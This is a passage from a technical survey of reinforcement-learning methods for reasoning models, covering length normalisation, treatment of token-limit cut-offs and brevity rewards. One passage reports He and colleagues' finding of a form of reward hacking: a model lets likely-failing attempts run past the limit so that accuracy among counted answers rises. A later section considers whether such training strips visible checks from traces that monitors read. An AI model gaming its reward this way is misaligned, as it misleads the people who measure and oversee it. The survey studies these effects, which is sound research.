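*Clip Your Sequences Fairly* (Mao, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) suggests, by contrast, that GSPO clips short responses more often than long ones. The spread in a response's total log-probability change between the old model and the new one grows with the square root of its length, while the change that GSPO allows grows in proportion to length. Given the spread that Mao and colleagues measured and the upper limit that Zheng and colleagues used, random variation alone would push about 34% of 1,000-token responses over the limit, but only 9% of 10,000-token ones. This clipping removes short correct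 answers more readily than long ones, which should weaken the pressure to be brief. Even so, lengthening responses with GSPO proved difficult in their experiments too, especially with a model of 1.7 billion parameters.

Mao and colleagues' method, FSPO, widens the band with the square root of the length, so that clipping removes about the same share of responses at every length. An 8-billion-parameter model trained with FSPO finished with an average of 48.98 on three maths benchmarks, against 46.83 with GSPO. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the clipping, because FSPO also removes the division by length, using the full ratio without the exponent $1/n_i$.

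The Qwen team has since moved away from length normalisation itself. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, tested it on a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model and found that training stayed stable but performance suffered, because the division biases the objective. They also softened the case against token ratios. The ratio for a whole response is a product of token ratios, and if each of these is $1+\delta_t$ with $\delta_t$ small, then

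$$\prod_{t=1}^{n}(1+\delta_t) \approx 1+\sum_{t=1}^{n}\delta_t$$

An objective that adds up token ratios therefore approximates the objective for the whole response, provided the model has changed little since it wrote the response. The approximation does not divide by response length.

### Balancing correct and wrong responses

LUSPO gives up the equal weighting of correct and wrong responses that sequence averaging provides. *Balanced Aggregation* (May 2026) tries to keep it. Huang and colleagues first work out what token averaging does to the balance. Suppose that $k$ of the $G$ responses are correct and that rewards are 1 or 0. The advantages are then

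$$A_+ = \sqrt{\frac{G-k}{k}}, \qquad A_- = -\sqrt{\frac{k}{G-k}}$$

Let $\bar n_+$ and $\bar n_-$ be the mean lengths of correct and wrong responses, and $N$ the number of tokens in the group. The correct responses contain $k\bar n_+$ tokens, and token averaging gives each a weight of $A_+/N$. Doing the same for the wrong responses gives the total weight of each side:

$$W_+ = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{N}\,\bar n_+, \qquad W_- = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{N}\,\bar n_-$$

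The two sides differ only in mean length, so the four-to-one ratio in the earlier example would hold for any mix of correct and wrong answers of those lengths.

Under sequence averaging each response has a total weight of $|A_i|/G$ whatever its length, so the lengths cancel and both sides come to $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$.

Balanced Aggregation averages over tokens separately among the correct and the wrong responses, then combines the two averages in proportion to the number of responses on each side:

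$$L_{\text{BA}} = -\frac{k}{G}\cdot\frac{\sum_{i\in +}A_iS_i}{N_+}\;-\;\frac{G-k}{G}\cdot\frac{\sum_{i\in -}A_iS_i}{N_-}$$

$N_+$ and $N_-$ are the numbers of tokens in the correct and wrong responses. Since $N_+ = k\bar n_+$, the rule in effect divides each response by the mean length of its own side instead of by its own length. In a group of four with two wrong answers, one of 200 tokens and one of 1,400, sequence averaging weights the penalty on each token by 1/800 in the shorter answer and 1/5,600 in the longer one. Balanced Aggregation uses 1/3,200 for both, so a wrong answer no longer gets a lighter per-token penalty for being longer than the other. But if all wrong answers double in length, the penalty on each of their tokens still halves.

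A theoretical result supports removing the differences within each side. Schwab (2026), in *Ascent Conditions for Length-Normalized Single-Rollout Policy Updates*, constructs a case in which dividing by length makes the model worse at its task. The model fails after 100 steps 10% of the time, succeeds in one step 10% of the time, and succeeds in 100 steps 80% of the time. Dividing by length gives the one-step success 100 times the weight of either other outcome. Making the one-step success more likely takes probability mainly from the long success, because that is the most likely outcome, and the update ends up making failure more likely too. In this example, failure becomes more likely only if the long success is more than about 33 times as long as the short one.

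Schwab also proves that the reversal can't happen if all successes share one weight and all failures share another. Balanced Aggregation nearly meets that condition on a single question. A reversal can also be temporary. In a simulation that Schwab followed through training, the length-normalised method lost ground at first, then recovered and overtook the method that doesn't divide by length.

Huang and colleagues compared the three rules on two models and two sets of maths questions, sampling 16 responses per question and training for 500 steps. The table shows average accuracy over six benchmarks, first at its peak during training and then at the last step.

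| Model and training set | Sequence averaging | Token averaging | Balanced Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO-17k | 35.8 / 34.5 | 36.0 / 33.6 | 36.3 / 34.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DAPO-17k | 49.5 / 44.8 | 48.8 / 43.6 | 49.3 / 47.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Polaris | 34.1 / 31.7 | 35.4 / 32.9 | 34.2 / 33.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Polaris | 48.1 / 46.1 | 48.4 / 43.5 | 48.8 / 46.4 |

Balanced Aggregation has the highest final accuracy in three of the four settings. It leads the next best rule by about two points in one of them and by only a few tenths of a point in the other two, and differences that small can't be interpreted without repeated runs. Its advantage over token averaging late in training is more consistent. The smaller model's accuracy fell about five points from its peak under token averaging and a little over two under Balanced Aggregation.

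The proposed explanation for which simple rule works better is that token averaging suits models whose responses vary a lot in length, such as Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while sequence averaging suits models whose wrong answers are much longer than their correct ones, such as Qwen3-1.7B. This is plausible, but it rests on only these two models, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B's final accuracy on DAPO-17k is evidence against it.

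Huang and colleagues also show that the loss drifted far above zero under token averaging and stayed near zero under the other two rules. This drift is evidence that wrong answers were longer, not that training had gone wrong. Before any update to the model that wrote the responses, the token-averaged loss equals $-\sum A_in_i/N$, which is positive whenever wrong answers are longer.

*VL Norm* (2025) instead aims to reduce noise, by treating short and long responses as noisy measurements of the same gradient and combining them so that the result varies as little as possible. An exponent sets how strongly it discounts long responses. Zero gives the Dr. GRPO rule, and one gives the least noise. On maths, 0.75 worked better than one, possibly because long solutions there should get more weight. The assumption of a shared gradient is questionable when wrong answers are longer than correct ones,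 because short and long responses then push the model in different directions.

### λ-GRPO: learning the preference

All of these rules fix the role of length in advance. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *λ-GRPO*, let training choose it. They start from token averaging and multiply each response's token terms by a weight $f_i$ that depends on how its length compares with the rest of the group:

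$$h_i = 1 + r\,\frac{n_i-\mu}{\sigma}, \qquad f_i = G\,\frac{\exp(h_i^{\lambda})}{\sum_{j=1}^{G}\exp(h_j^{\lambda})}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the lengths in the group, and $r$, set to 1/9, controls how sensitive the weights are to length. A positive $\lambda$ gives more weight to longer responses, a negative $\lambda$ gives more to shorter ones, and zero gives plain token averaging. The direction doesn't depend on whether a response is correct. With $\lambda=1$, a response three standard deviations above the mean length gets about twice the weight per token of a response three standard deviations below it.

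Training starts at $\lambda=0$ and adjusts $\lambda$ by gradient descent along with the model. Wang and colleagues do not report the values it reached, or even its sign, so readers cannot tell which preference the models learned.

The gradient formula shows that $\lambda$ rises when the longer responses in a group have the higher advantages and falls when they have the lower ones. In the earlier example, with correct answers of 200 tokens and wrong ones of 800, the gradient is negative. The weights then shift towards the short correct answers, which improves the objective, but also away from the long wrong ones, which weakens the penalty on them. Liu and colleagues found the same fault in sequence averaging. The update for $\lambda$ does not measure whether a different preference would make the model more accurate later.

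λ-GRPO improved accuracy but hardly changed response length. Averaged over eight maths benchmarks, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters scored 37.8, 43.8 and 53.5 with λ-GRPO, between 1.0 and 1.6 points above the better of sequence and token averaging. On the 3-billion-parameter model, responses under sequence averaging peaked near 950 tokens in the first steps and settled at 680 to 700, while those under token averaging and λ-GRPO settled at about 660 to 690. Responses were limited to 2,048 tokens, so these experiments provide little evidence about models that reason for tens of thousands of tokens.

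### Longer responses and better ones

Length and accuracy do not always rise together, although the Meituan team reads faster growth in length as a sign of greater ability. λ-GRPO raised accuracy without faster growth, and Mao and colleagues found growth without much gain in one comparison. They trained the same models with FSPO and with a version of RLOO that also uses one ratio per response, but without the exponent $1/n_i$ and with a fixed clipping band. Under RLOO, responses eventually became extremely long, much of the added text was filler, and rewards levelled off. FSPO kept improving at a moderate length. Both methods use the same averaging rule, so the comparison shows that clipping alone can change length a great deal. When the ratio has no exponent, a fixed band removes long responses more often than short ones, so long wrong answers probably escaped their penalty.

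The training questions can outweigh both. When the Meituan team trained its vision-language model on a mixed set of science questions, GSPO shortened the responses. Adding harder maths problems made them longer under the same loss. LUSPO beat GSPO by 2.3 points in the run where length grew and by 2.0 where it collapsed, so its advantage can't come only from preventing collapse.

On AIME 2024, Mao and colleagues found that models trained with GRPO and GSPO hit the token limit much more often than those trained with FSPO, but their responses that stayed under the limit were slightly shorter. Mean length over all responses would not show these two differences separately.

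None of these experiments systematically examined the content of the traces. Mao and colleagues mention filler but give no count of it and no method for identifying it. Wang and colleagues measured entropy, which does not show whether the text explains the answer. LUSPO added more than 4,000 tokens to the larger text model's average response, but the model also gained 17 points on AIME 2025, so the extra tokens were probably not all padding. Accuracy on maths problems does not show whether a monitor could learn more from the 11,000-token traces than from the 6,800-token ones.

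## Responses that hit the token limit

Without a cap on length, a model stuck in a loop would never stop. A cap also limits delays, because the rest of the batch usually has to wait for the slowest response. Long responses also take disproportionately more computation, because the work of relating each token to the earlier ones grows with the square of the length.

The token limit is usually well above the average response length. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce DeepSeek's results, lists a limit of 24,000 tokens for the Light-R1 models, whose responses settled at about 9,000. Lower limits cut off many more responses. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a run with a limit of about 8,000 tokens, which about 40% of responses hit at first.

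### What the grader receives

A response that hits the token limit in the middle of a derivation has no final answer, so it gets the same score as a wrong one. A sound solution that needed 200 more tokens therefore gets no more credit than a response that repeated the same sentence for its last 5,000.

A cut-off response occasionally scores as correct. Liu, Liu and colleagues found that weaker models sometimes give the right answer and then keep producing aimless text until they reach the limit. The grader finds the answer and gives full reward, so training reinforces the aimless text as well.

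The proportion of cut-off responses that were sound rather than hopeless depends on the limit. DeepSeek's distilled models, which learned from DeepSeek-R1's outputs, average over 10,000 tokens on the 2024 AIME, so an 8K limit interrupts a lot of ordinary reasoning. Much longer limits mostly cut off hopeless responses. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) tested versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model with limits of 32K and 64K, and the share of cut-off responses hardly changed. Most responses that passed 32K tokens also passed 64K, so they had not been close to an answer at 32K.

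### What each treatment adds to the update

A developer can mask cut-off responses out of the loss instead of scoring them as wrong. Masking sets a cut-off response's advantage to zero, so its tokens contribute no gradient. The response can still affect the advantages of the others in its group if its score of zero is included in the group's mean and standard deviation.

Suppose a group of eight responses contains two that are correct, two that finished with a wrong answer and four that hit the limit. With rewards of 1 and 0, the advantages are as follows.

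| Treatment | Correct | Finished but wrong | Cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored as wrong | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Masked, but counted in the group mean | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0 |
| Masked and left out of the group mean | +1 | −1 | 0 |

Scoring cut-off responses as wrong makes all their tokens less likely, including any sound steps. If a response was looping, training penalises every repetition, though only lightly when the loss is averaged over each response's tokens. Masking cut-off responses from the loss avoids penalising the sound steps, but it also leaves the loops unpenalised.

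The two kinds of masking differ in how much they encourage the model to finish. In the second row, the advantages of the four finished responses add up to +2.31, so on balance training makes finishing more likely. In the third row, they add up to zero, and training only favours correct finished responses over wrong ones.

He and colleagues give a formula that makes this more precise. On a given question, let $f$ be the share of responses that finish and $c$ the share of finished responses that are correct. Since cut-off responses score zero, the average reward is $J = fc$, and its gradient is

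$$\nabla J = f\,\nabla c + c\,\nabla f$$

Training can therefore raise the reward through better answers, the first term, or simply through more finished ones, the second. Applying the policy gradient formula to the masked losses, without the division by the standard deviation or by length, gives

$$\text{counted in the mean:}\quad f\,\nabla c + (1-f)\,c\,\nabla f$$

$$\text{left out of the mean:}\quad f\,\nabla c$$

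If 40% of responses hit the token limit, masking them but counting their rewards in the mean keeps 40% of the pressure to finish. Leaving them out of the mean as well removes that pressure.

He and colleagues compared all three treatments on DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter model with a limit of 8K, and the results followed the order the formulas suggest. The share of cut-off responses fell quickly when they counted as wrong and rose steadily when they were masked and left out of the mean. The version that counted masked responses in the mean came between the other two. In the run that left them out, accuracy among finished responses improved, but accuracy over all responses declined. He and colleagues describe this as a form of reward hacking. A model can raise $c$ without solving anything new if the attempts most likely to fail run past the limit, where they no longer count.

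With a 32K-token limit at test time, all three models had the same accuracy on the 2024 AIME, but the one trained without masking used far fewer tokens. He et al. therefore left masking out of their final recipe.

Over the first 100 steps of He and colleagues' unmasked training, overall accuracy rose, but accuracy among finished responses fell sharply. The model may have rushed its answers to get under the limit. Alternatively, it may have begun to finish attempts at harder problems, which would lower the average even if no individual answer got worse. The researchers don't distinguish between these explanations, though the unchanged AIME score suggests that any harm did not last.

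### A penalty that grows near the limit

*DAPO* objects to scoring cut-off responses as wrong because a model may take the penalty as evidence against sound reasoning. Yu and colleagues first tried masking, then added a "soft overlong punishment" that begins before the limit:

$$R_{\text{length}}(y)=\begin{cases}0, & |y|\le L_{\max}-L_{\text{cache}}\\[4pt] \dfrac{(L_{\max}-L_{\text{cache}})-|y|}{L_{\text{cache}}}, & L_{\max}-L_{\text{cache}}<|y|\le L_{\max}\\[6pt] -1, & |y|>L_{\max}\end{cases}$$

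Here $|y|$ is the length of the response in tokens, $L_{\max}$ is the limit and $L_{\text{cache}}$ is the width of a buffer just below it. Yu and colleagues used a limit of 20,480 and a buffer of 4,096, so the penalty starts at 16,384 tokens. A response of 18,432 tokens is halfway through the buffer, so its penalty is (16,384 − 18,432)/4,096, or −0.5. The total reward is this penalty plus a base reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else.

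| Length in tokens | Penalty | Reward if correct | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 16,384 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 17,408 | −0.25 | 0.75 | −1.25 |
| 18,432 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| 20,480 | −1 | 0 | −2 |

A response that reaches the token limit without an answer gets a reward of −2, twice the penalty for a short wrong answer. A correct answer always scores higher than a wrong one, regardless of length.

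The effect on the model depends on the rest of the group. Suppose 8 of 16 responses are correct and one of those has 18,432 tokens. Its advantage is about +0.54, compared with +1.06 for the other correct responses, so training still encourages it, but about half as strongly. If 13 of the 16 are correct, the group's average reward is about 0.59, which is higher than the long correct response's reward, so training makes that response less likely. Training can therefore discourage a correct response on an easy question even if it would encourage one of the same length on a hard question.

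Dividing by the standard deviation can make this gradual penalty abrupt. If all 16 responses are correct and one of them extends into the buffer, that response has an advantage of −3.87 whether it exceeds 16,384 tokens by 100 or by 4,000, because the standard deviation shrinks along with the penalty. The full DAPO recipe avoids this by discarding questions on which every response is correct, but anyone who uses only the penalty should expect the problem.

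When Yu and colleagues added techniques one at a time, masking raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 30% to 36% and made training noticeably more stable. A change to the clipping range then raised accuracy to 38%, and the soft penalty raised it to 41%. The gains from masking and the penalty are both larger than the noise Mu and colleagues measured when they repeatedly tested one model, but Yu and colleagues report only one order of additions and no repeated training runs. If masking stayed on when they added the penalty, as the cumulative list implies, cut-off responses could no longer contribute their own gradient. The penalty's three-point gain would then come from penalising long finished answers and from changes in the group mean.

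### Masking at short and long limits

DAPO reported a six-point gain from masking, but He and colleagues saw no gain in their test. Two other sets of experiments varied the token limit, and in both, masking helped most when the limit was short.

Liu, Liu and colleagues trained the base and aligned versions of Qwen3-8B with limits of about 8,000, 16,000 and 20,000 tokens. Masking cut-off responses helped substantially at 8,000 tokens and much less at 20,000. More of the cut-off responses at 8,000 tokens were simply long. Those at 20,000 were more often repetitive or unable to stop, so masking them protects little useful reasoning.

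They report that masking led to longer responses with the 20,000-token limit, as expected when a length penalty is removed. With the 8,000-token limit, they report shorter responses and suggest that masking encourages conciseness. The shorter responses are difficult to explain from the loss, since masking removes pressure to finish, and He and colleagues saw the opposite at a similar limit. The starting models differed, which may explain some of the discrepancy.

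Masking also seemed to reduce looping. As the aligned model trained, a growing share of its cut-off responses were repetitive, but with masking this share fell and stayed low. Liu, Liu and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to tell a finished response from an interrupted one. However, the share would also fall if more non-repetitive responses hit the limit, because it is measured only among cut-off responses.

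*AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), a report on a 7-billion-parameter model from NVIDIA, tested masking at four successive limits. At 8K, where about 30% of responses initially ran over, masking gave a notable benefit. The benefit was smaller at 16K and close to zero at 24K. At 32K the model trained without masking did better:

| Test | 32K at test time, masked | 32K, unmasked | 64K at test time, masked | 64K, unmasked |
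|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 70.2 | 71.4 | 72.4 | 73.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 62.3 | 63.5 | 64.5 | 64.8 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 52.0 | 53.5 | 53.5 | 54.5 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 45.1 | 48.0 | 45.7 | 48.7 |

On the two mathematics tests, doubling the token limit at test time closes half or more of the gap, so some of the masked model's disadvantage probably came from responses that hit the limit during the test rather than from worse reasoning. The gaps are also small. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* reports a standard deviation of 0.7 points for an AIME 2024 score averaged over 64 attempts, so a difference of 1.2 points could be chance. The gap of about three points on the newer programming test is less likely to be chance.

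Full masking can also let responses grow to fill the available space. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Training Bottlenecks*, trained small Qwen3 models to write code and found that masking every cut-off response made length grow faster and level off closer to the limit. Accuracy rose quickly and then fell. Their alternative never masks a cut-off response that is already known to be wrong or whose last 128 tokens repeat the 128 before them, and it masks the rest with a set probability. It applies the mask after calculating the group mean, so some pressure to finish remains.

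This conditional version was more stable and finished with higher accuracy than full masking or no masking. It did little to limit length, since responses grew about as fast when 30% of the eligible ones were masked as when all of them were. The repetition test also misses some loops. It catches a sentence that repeats every 64 tokens but not one that repeats every 100, because the two 128-token blocks then don't line up.

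Masking responses that hit the limit can leave too little to learn from. Verma describes a run that stalled because most responses were legitimately long and hit the limit. If only two responses in a group finish and each has an even chance of being correct, they get the same score half the time. When masked responses are left out of the mean, a group with identical scores provides no learning signal. The cause was not visible in the loss curve. Verma's remedy was to raise the limit and routinely check what fraction of the batch each filter removes.

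### Short limits first

Some developers start with a short limit and raise it as the model improves. Luo, Tan and colleagues popularised this approach with DeepScaleR, a 1.5-billion-parameter model they trained from one of DeepSeek's distilled models. They began with a limit of 8K tokens, then raised it to 16K at step 1,040 and 24K at step 1,520. Responses earned 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

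The model card *DeepScaleR 1.5B Preview* reports that accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 22.9% to 33% during the first stage. The same team's card for a later model, *DeepCoder 1.5B Preview*, reports 38% after the second stage and 43% after the third. Luo and colleagues' own table lists the starting model at 28.8%. The 22.9% figure may be lower because of a tighter token limit at test time.

Training DeepScaleR took 3,800 GPU hours, compared with an estimated 70,000 to repeat DeepSeek's procedure on a model of that size. Raising the token limit in stages accounts for only part of the difference. DeepScaleR also started from a model that could already reason at length, and the estimate assumes about 8,000 training steps.

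He and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison on the distilled 7-billion-parameter model. One run used a 16K-token limit throughout, while the other used 8K until step 540 and 16K afterwards. Both reached about 60% on the 2024 AIME, and the staged run saved roughly 100 hours over 1,000 steps. Responses got longer and accuracy improved as soon as the limit rose, so the short first stage had not permanently restricted the model to brief reasoning.

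In the main run of the mathematics model, the first stage of training reduced average AIME responses from about 12,500 tokens to 5,400, with no loss of accuracy at a 32K test limit. More than half of the original text was therefore unnecessary for getting those answers right, though it could still have been useful to someone reading the trace.

Counting responses over the current token limit as failures pushes a model to write shorter ones. *MiroMind-M1* (2025), which describes models trained on a similar schedule, reports doing this specifically to encourage concise answers. Even a fixed limit has some of this effect. In the experiments in *PAEC* (2026), about a tenth of responses exceeded the limit at the start of training, and that share fell rapidly as the model adapted.

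*AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* reports that accuracy dropped at first during the 8K stage, then recovered to about its original level. Skipping the stage nevertheless led to worse results later. The paper hypothesizes that the model learns to compress its reasoning during this stage and then makes better use of the larger token limit in later stages.

Developers who want a model to use more tokens than it had in training may prefer masking. *DeepCoder 1.5B Preview* credits masking with allowing a model trained at 32K tokens to work at 64K. Others use the limit to shorten responses. ThinkPrune lowers the limit in steps, and *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) gives zero reward to correct answers above a chosen length.

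### The end of the trace

Models often use the last part of a trace to check a result, reconsider an approach or state what they have decided to do. The studies report accuracy, length and sometimes repetition. None of them measured how the treatment of cut-off responses affects the last part of the trace, or whether training one way rather than another makes traces more useful to a monitor, so the implications for monitoring are inferred from the loss functions.

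If cut-off responses count as wrong, a model that has found an answer after 7,500 tokens of an 8,000-token allowance can score by stating it immediately, but gets nothing if it runs a check that exceeds the limit. Training should therefore remove checks near the limit first, although it also favours traces that reach a stated conclusion. DAPO's soft penalty similarly discourages checks in the last fifth of the allowance. According to *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1*, responses in the DAPO run averaged around 5,000 tokens, so the penalty probably did not apply to most of them. Masking does not directly discourage late checks, but if responses grow towards the limit, more traces will end before the model states a decision.

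Some evidence suggests that shorter reasoning contains less visible checking. *Anti-Length Shift* (2026) tracked words such as "however" and "wait", which often begin a new stretch of reasoning, and found that they became more common as responses grew longer, on both easy and hard problems. A limit that shortens responses could reverse this increase, but the study only counted words and did not establish whether real checks follow them.

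*Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) tested more directly whether cut-offs make such words disappear. The researchers taught a model to use a "Wait" marker, then applied reinforcement learning with a limit of 8,192 tokens. After 400 steps, the marker's frequency in finished responses had fallen to 0.03% of its earlier level, while accuracy had risen from 43.9% to 68.2%. The share of cut-off responses had fallen only from 23.3% to 18.6%. Using a rule they had set in advance, the researchers concluded that training penalised the marker itself and not just long responses. The small change in cut-offs supports this conclusion. However, about a fifth of responses still hit the limit during training, and if those contained the marker more often, the penalty on them could have helped remove it from finished responses too.

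Supervised training can also teach a model to stop reasoning. For the *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (2025), researchers cut reasoning traces at 20,000 tokens, inserted the marker that closes the reasoning, and trained on the result. When they trained on the whole text, the share of overlong responses on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, rose from 18.2% to 49.6%. One likely reason is that each example contained about 20,000 tokens of unfinished reasoning and only one closing marker. The researchers also tried training on the marker alone, and they chose a 30,000-token budget for the final model because the shorter one had hurt benchmark results. A model trained this way learns to stop at a certain length whether or not it has reached a conclusion, so a monitor may find no decision at the end of the trace even though the model goes on to answer.

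## Rewards for brevity and target lengths

A token limit directly affects only responses that reach it. To shorten reasoning on easy questions too, a developer can make the reward depend on length even for responses well below the limit. The best-known designs date from early 2025, when the first open reasoning models were writing far more than simple questions needed. Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, asked DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter model what 1 + 1 is, and it wrote more than a page before answering.

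### A discount for long correct answers

Arora and Zanette give a wrong response nothing and a correct response a reward that shrinks as it gets longer:

$$r_i = c_i\,\big(1-\alpha\,\sigma(z_i)\big), \qquad z_i=\frac{n_i-\mu_+}{s_+}$$

Here $c_i$ is 1 if response $i$ is correct and 0 otherwise, and $n_i$ is its length. $\mu_+$ and $s_+$ are the mean and standard deviation of the lengths of the correct responses to the same question. The sigmoid function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the penalty.

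With $\alpha=0.4$, a correct response one standard deviation shorter than average earns a reward of 1 − 0.4 × 0.27, or 0.89. One of average length earns 0.80, and one a standard deviation longer earns 0.71. A correct response of any length earns more than 0.6, so it always scores higher than a wrong one.

Because the reward measures length in standard deviations, the same difference in reward might correspond to 50 tokens on an arithmetic question and 3,000 on a competition problem. This prevents long solutions to hard problems from getting the largest penalties, while still giving relatively short ones a higher reward.

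Arora and Zanette prove that, under idealised conditions, including that the model can learn any distribution over responses, the model that maximises this reward is as accurate as one trained for accuracy alone. The proof applies only to the end of training. In their experiments, $\alpha=0.4$ shortened responses so fast that accuracy dropped more than with weaker penalties, probably because the model had no time to adapt.

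Training took only 100 steps on 3,200 maths problems. At $\alpha=0.1$, the 7-billion-parameter model's responses on MATH-500, a 500-problem sample of MATH, fell from about 4,000 tokens to 2,800, and accuracy fell by 1%. At $\alpha=0.2$, its responses on the 2024 AIME fell from about 14,000 tokens to 9,000, and accuracy fell by 2%.

Some of that saving came from reinforcement learning itself, since responses also got shorter at $\alpha=0$. Compared with training at $\alpha=0$, training at $\alpha=0.2$ cut token use by 77% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and by 22% on the AIME. The model therefore shortened its answers to easy problems much more than its answers to hard ones, although the formula contains no measure of difficulty.

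### How the standard deviation cancels the penalty's strength

The value of $\alpha$ can lose its effect when a developer combines this reward with GRPO. The cause is the division by the standard deviation, which can also make DAPO's soft penalty abrupt. If every response in a group is correct, the rewards differ only through the length term. Their mean is $1-\alpha\bar\sigma$, where $\bar\sigma$ is the average of the sigmoid values, and their standard deviation is $\alpha$ times that of the sigmoid values. The advantage becomes

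$$A_i=\frac{\big(1-\alpha\,\sigma(z_i)\big)-\big(1-\alpha\,\bar\sigma\big)}{\alpha\,\operatorname{std}(\sigma(z))}=-\frac{\sigma(z_i)-\bar\sigma}{\operatorname{std}(\sigma(z))}$$

and $\alpha$ has cancelled out.

The table compares a strong and a weak penalty in two groups of eight responses. In each group, half of the correct responses are one standard deviation shorter than average and half are one standard deviation longer.

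| Group | α | Short correct | Long correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight correct | 0.4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | none |
| All eight correct | 0.05 | +1.00 | −1.00 | none |
| Four correct, four wrong | 0.4 | +1.21 | +0.76 | −0.99 |
| Four correct, four wrong | 0.05 | +1.02 | +0.98 | −1.00 |

In the mixed group, lowering $\alpha$ from 0.4 to 0.05 shrinks the gap between short and long correct responses from 0.46 to 0.05, as intended. When all eight responses are correct, the gap is 2 at either setting, as large as the gap between right and wrong answers in the mixed group. A developer who sets a small $\alpha$ to favor brevity slightly will therefore favor it very strongly on every question the model reliably answers correctly, and the number of such questions grows as training succeeds.

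Arora and Zanette work out a similar case in which rewards are spread evenly between $1-\alpha$ and 1. The shortest response then has an advantage of $\sqrt3$, whatever $\alpha$ is. When they trained with advantages divided by the standard deviation, response length fell rapidly and accuracy also fell.

They avoid the problem by using RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), which subtracts the average reward of the other responses and does not divide by anything:

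$$A_i=r_i-\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i} r_j$$

The advantages in the all-correct group are then about ±0.11 at $\alpha=0.4$ and ±0.013 at $\alpha=0.05$. Dr. GRPO avoids the problem in the same way. DAPO avoids it by filtering out questions with only correct responses, but those are the questions on which shortening would be safest.

### Rewards relative to the group

Kimi k1.5, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot described in January 2025, learned from a reward that compares each response with the shortest and longest in its group. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, write it as

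$$r_i=c_i+\beta\,\ell_i,\qquad \lambda_i=0.5-\frac{n_i-n_{\min}}{n_{\max}-n_{\min}},\qquad \ell_i=\begin{cases}\lambda_i & \text{if correct}\\ \min(0,\lambda_i) & \text{if wrong}\end{cases}$$

where $\beta$ is the weight of the length reward. In a group whose responses range from 1,000 to 3,000 tokens, a correct response of 1,000 tokens has a length term of +0.5, one of 2,000 tokens has 0 and one of 3,000 has −0.5. A wrong response gains nothing by being short but loses up to 0.5 by being long. This differs from Arora and Zanette's reward, under which all wrong responses score zero, and it directly counters the tendency of sequence averaging to let wrong answers grow.

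The reward depends heavily on the shortest and longest responses. If all the responses have between 1,000 and 1,020 tokens, the longest still loses 0.5 and the shortest still gains 0.5, despite the trivial difference in length. If one response instead runs to 30,000 tokens, the others all get nearly the same reward. When every response is correct, dividing by the standard deviation cancels $\beta$ just as it cancels $\alpha$, so this design needs the same precautions.

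### Asking for a length

A user may want to choose how long the model reasons. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, added an instruction such as "Think for 1,000 tokens" to each training question and penalised the distance from the requested length $n^*$:

$$r_i=c_i-\alpha\,|n^*-n_i|$$

L1-Exact subtracts $\alpha = 0.0003$ from the reward for each token by which a response misses its target length, whether it is too short or too long. Missing by 1,000 tokens therefore reduces the reward by 0.3, and missing by about 3,300 cancels the whole reward for a correct answer. A model that solves a problem in 400 tokens when asked for 2,000 gets a higher reward if it writes 1,600 more, whether or not the extra tokens contain any reasoning.

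A second version, L1-Max, treats the requested length as a ceiling:

$$r_i=c_i\cdot\operatorname{clip}\big(\alpha\,(n^*-n_i)+0.5,\;0,\;1\big)$$

A correct response at exactly the requested length receives a reward of 0.5. The reward rises towards 1 for shorter responses and falls towards 0 for longer ones, so a correct response that runs slightly over still receives more than a wrong answer.

Aggarwal and Welleck trained both versions with GRPO, starting from DeepScaleR's 1.5-billion-parameter model and requesting between 100 and 4,000 tokens. With the usual division by the standard deviation, $\alpha$ cancels in L1-Exact when the responses are all correct or all wrong, because their rewards then differ only in the length penalty, which applies to wrong responses too. On a question the model cannot solve, training would therefore push it strongly towards the requested length. The damage should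 be smaller than with a pure brevity reward, which pushes towards ever shorter responses.

As a baseline, Aggarwal and Welleck trained the same model with a 4,000-token limit and no length reward. L1-Exact scored about 1% lower than this baseline, and L1-Max matched it. At limits of 512 and 1,024 tokens, both versions scored 20 to 25 points higher than S1, a method that forces a model to stop or continue by inserting words into its output. Across four maths benchmarks, L1-Max scored 47.8% and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 45.6%, each using a little over 800 tokens. That was striking for such a small model in March 2025, although GPT-4o had no training in long reasoning and is now several generations old.

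On maths problems, the average length of L1-Exact's responses was within about 3% of the requested length. Responses that were too long and too short cancel out in this average. The root-mean-square error, in which they do not cancel, was 18%, and further training reduced it to 10%. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the average error was about 40%.

Larger developers adopted the method quickly. According to the *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025), the South Korean company Naver trained its model for about 300 steps with the L1-Exact reward, then about 100 with L1-Max. To speed up learning, Naver used five target lengths between 1,024 and 16,384 tokens instead of sampling from a continuous range.

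### Lowering the hard limit

ThinkPrune needs no length term. It sets the token limit $L$ well below the model's usual length and scores whatever fits:

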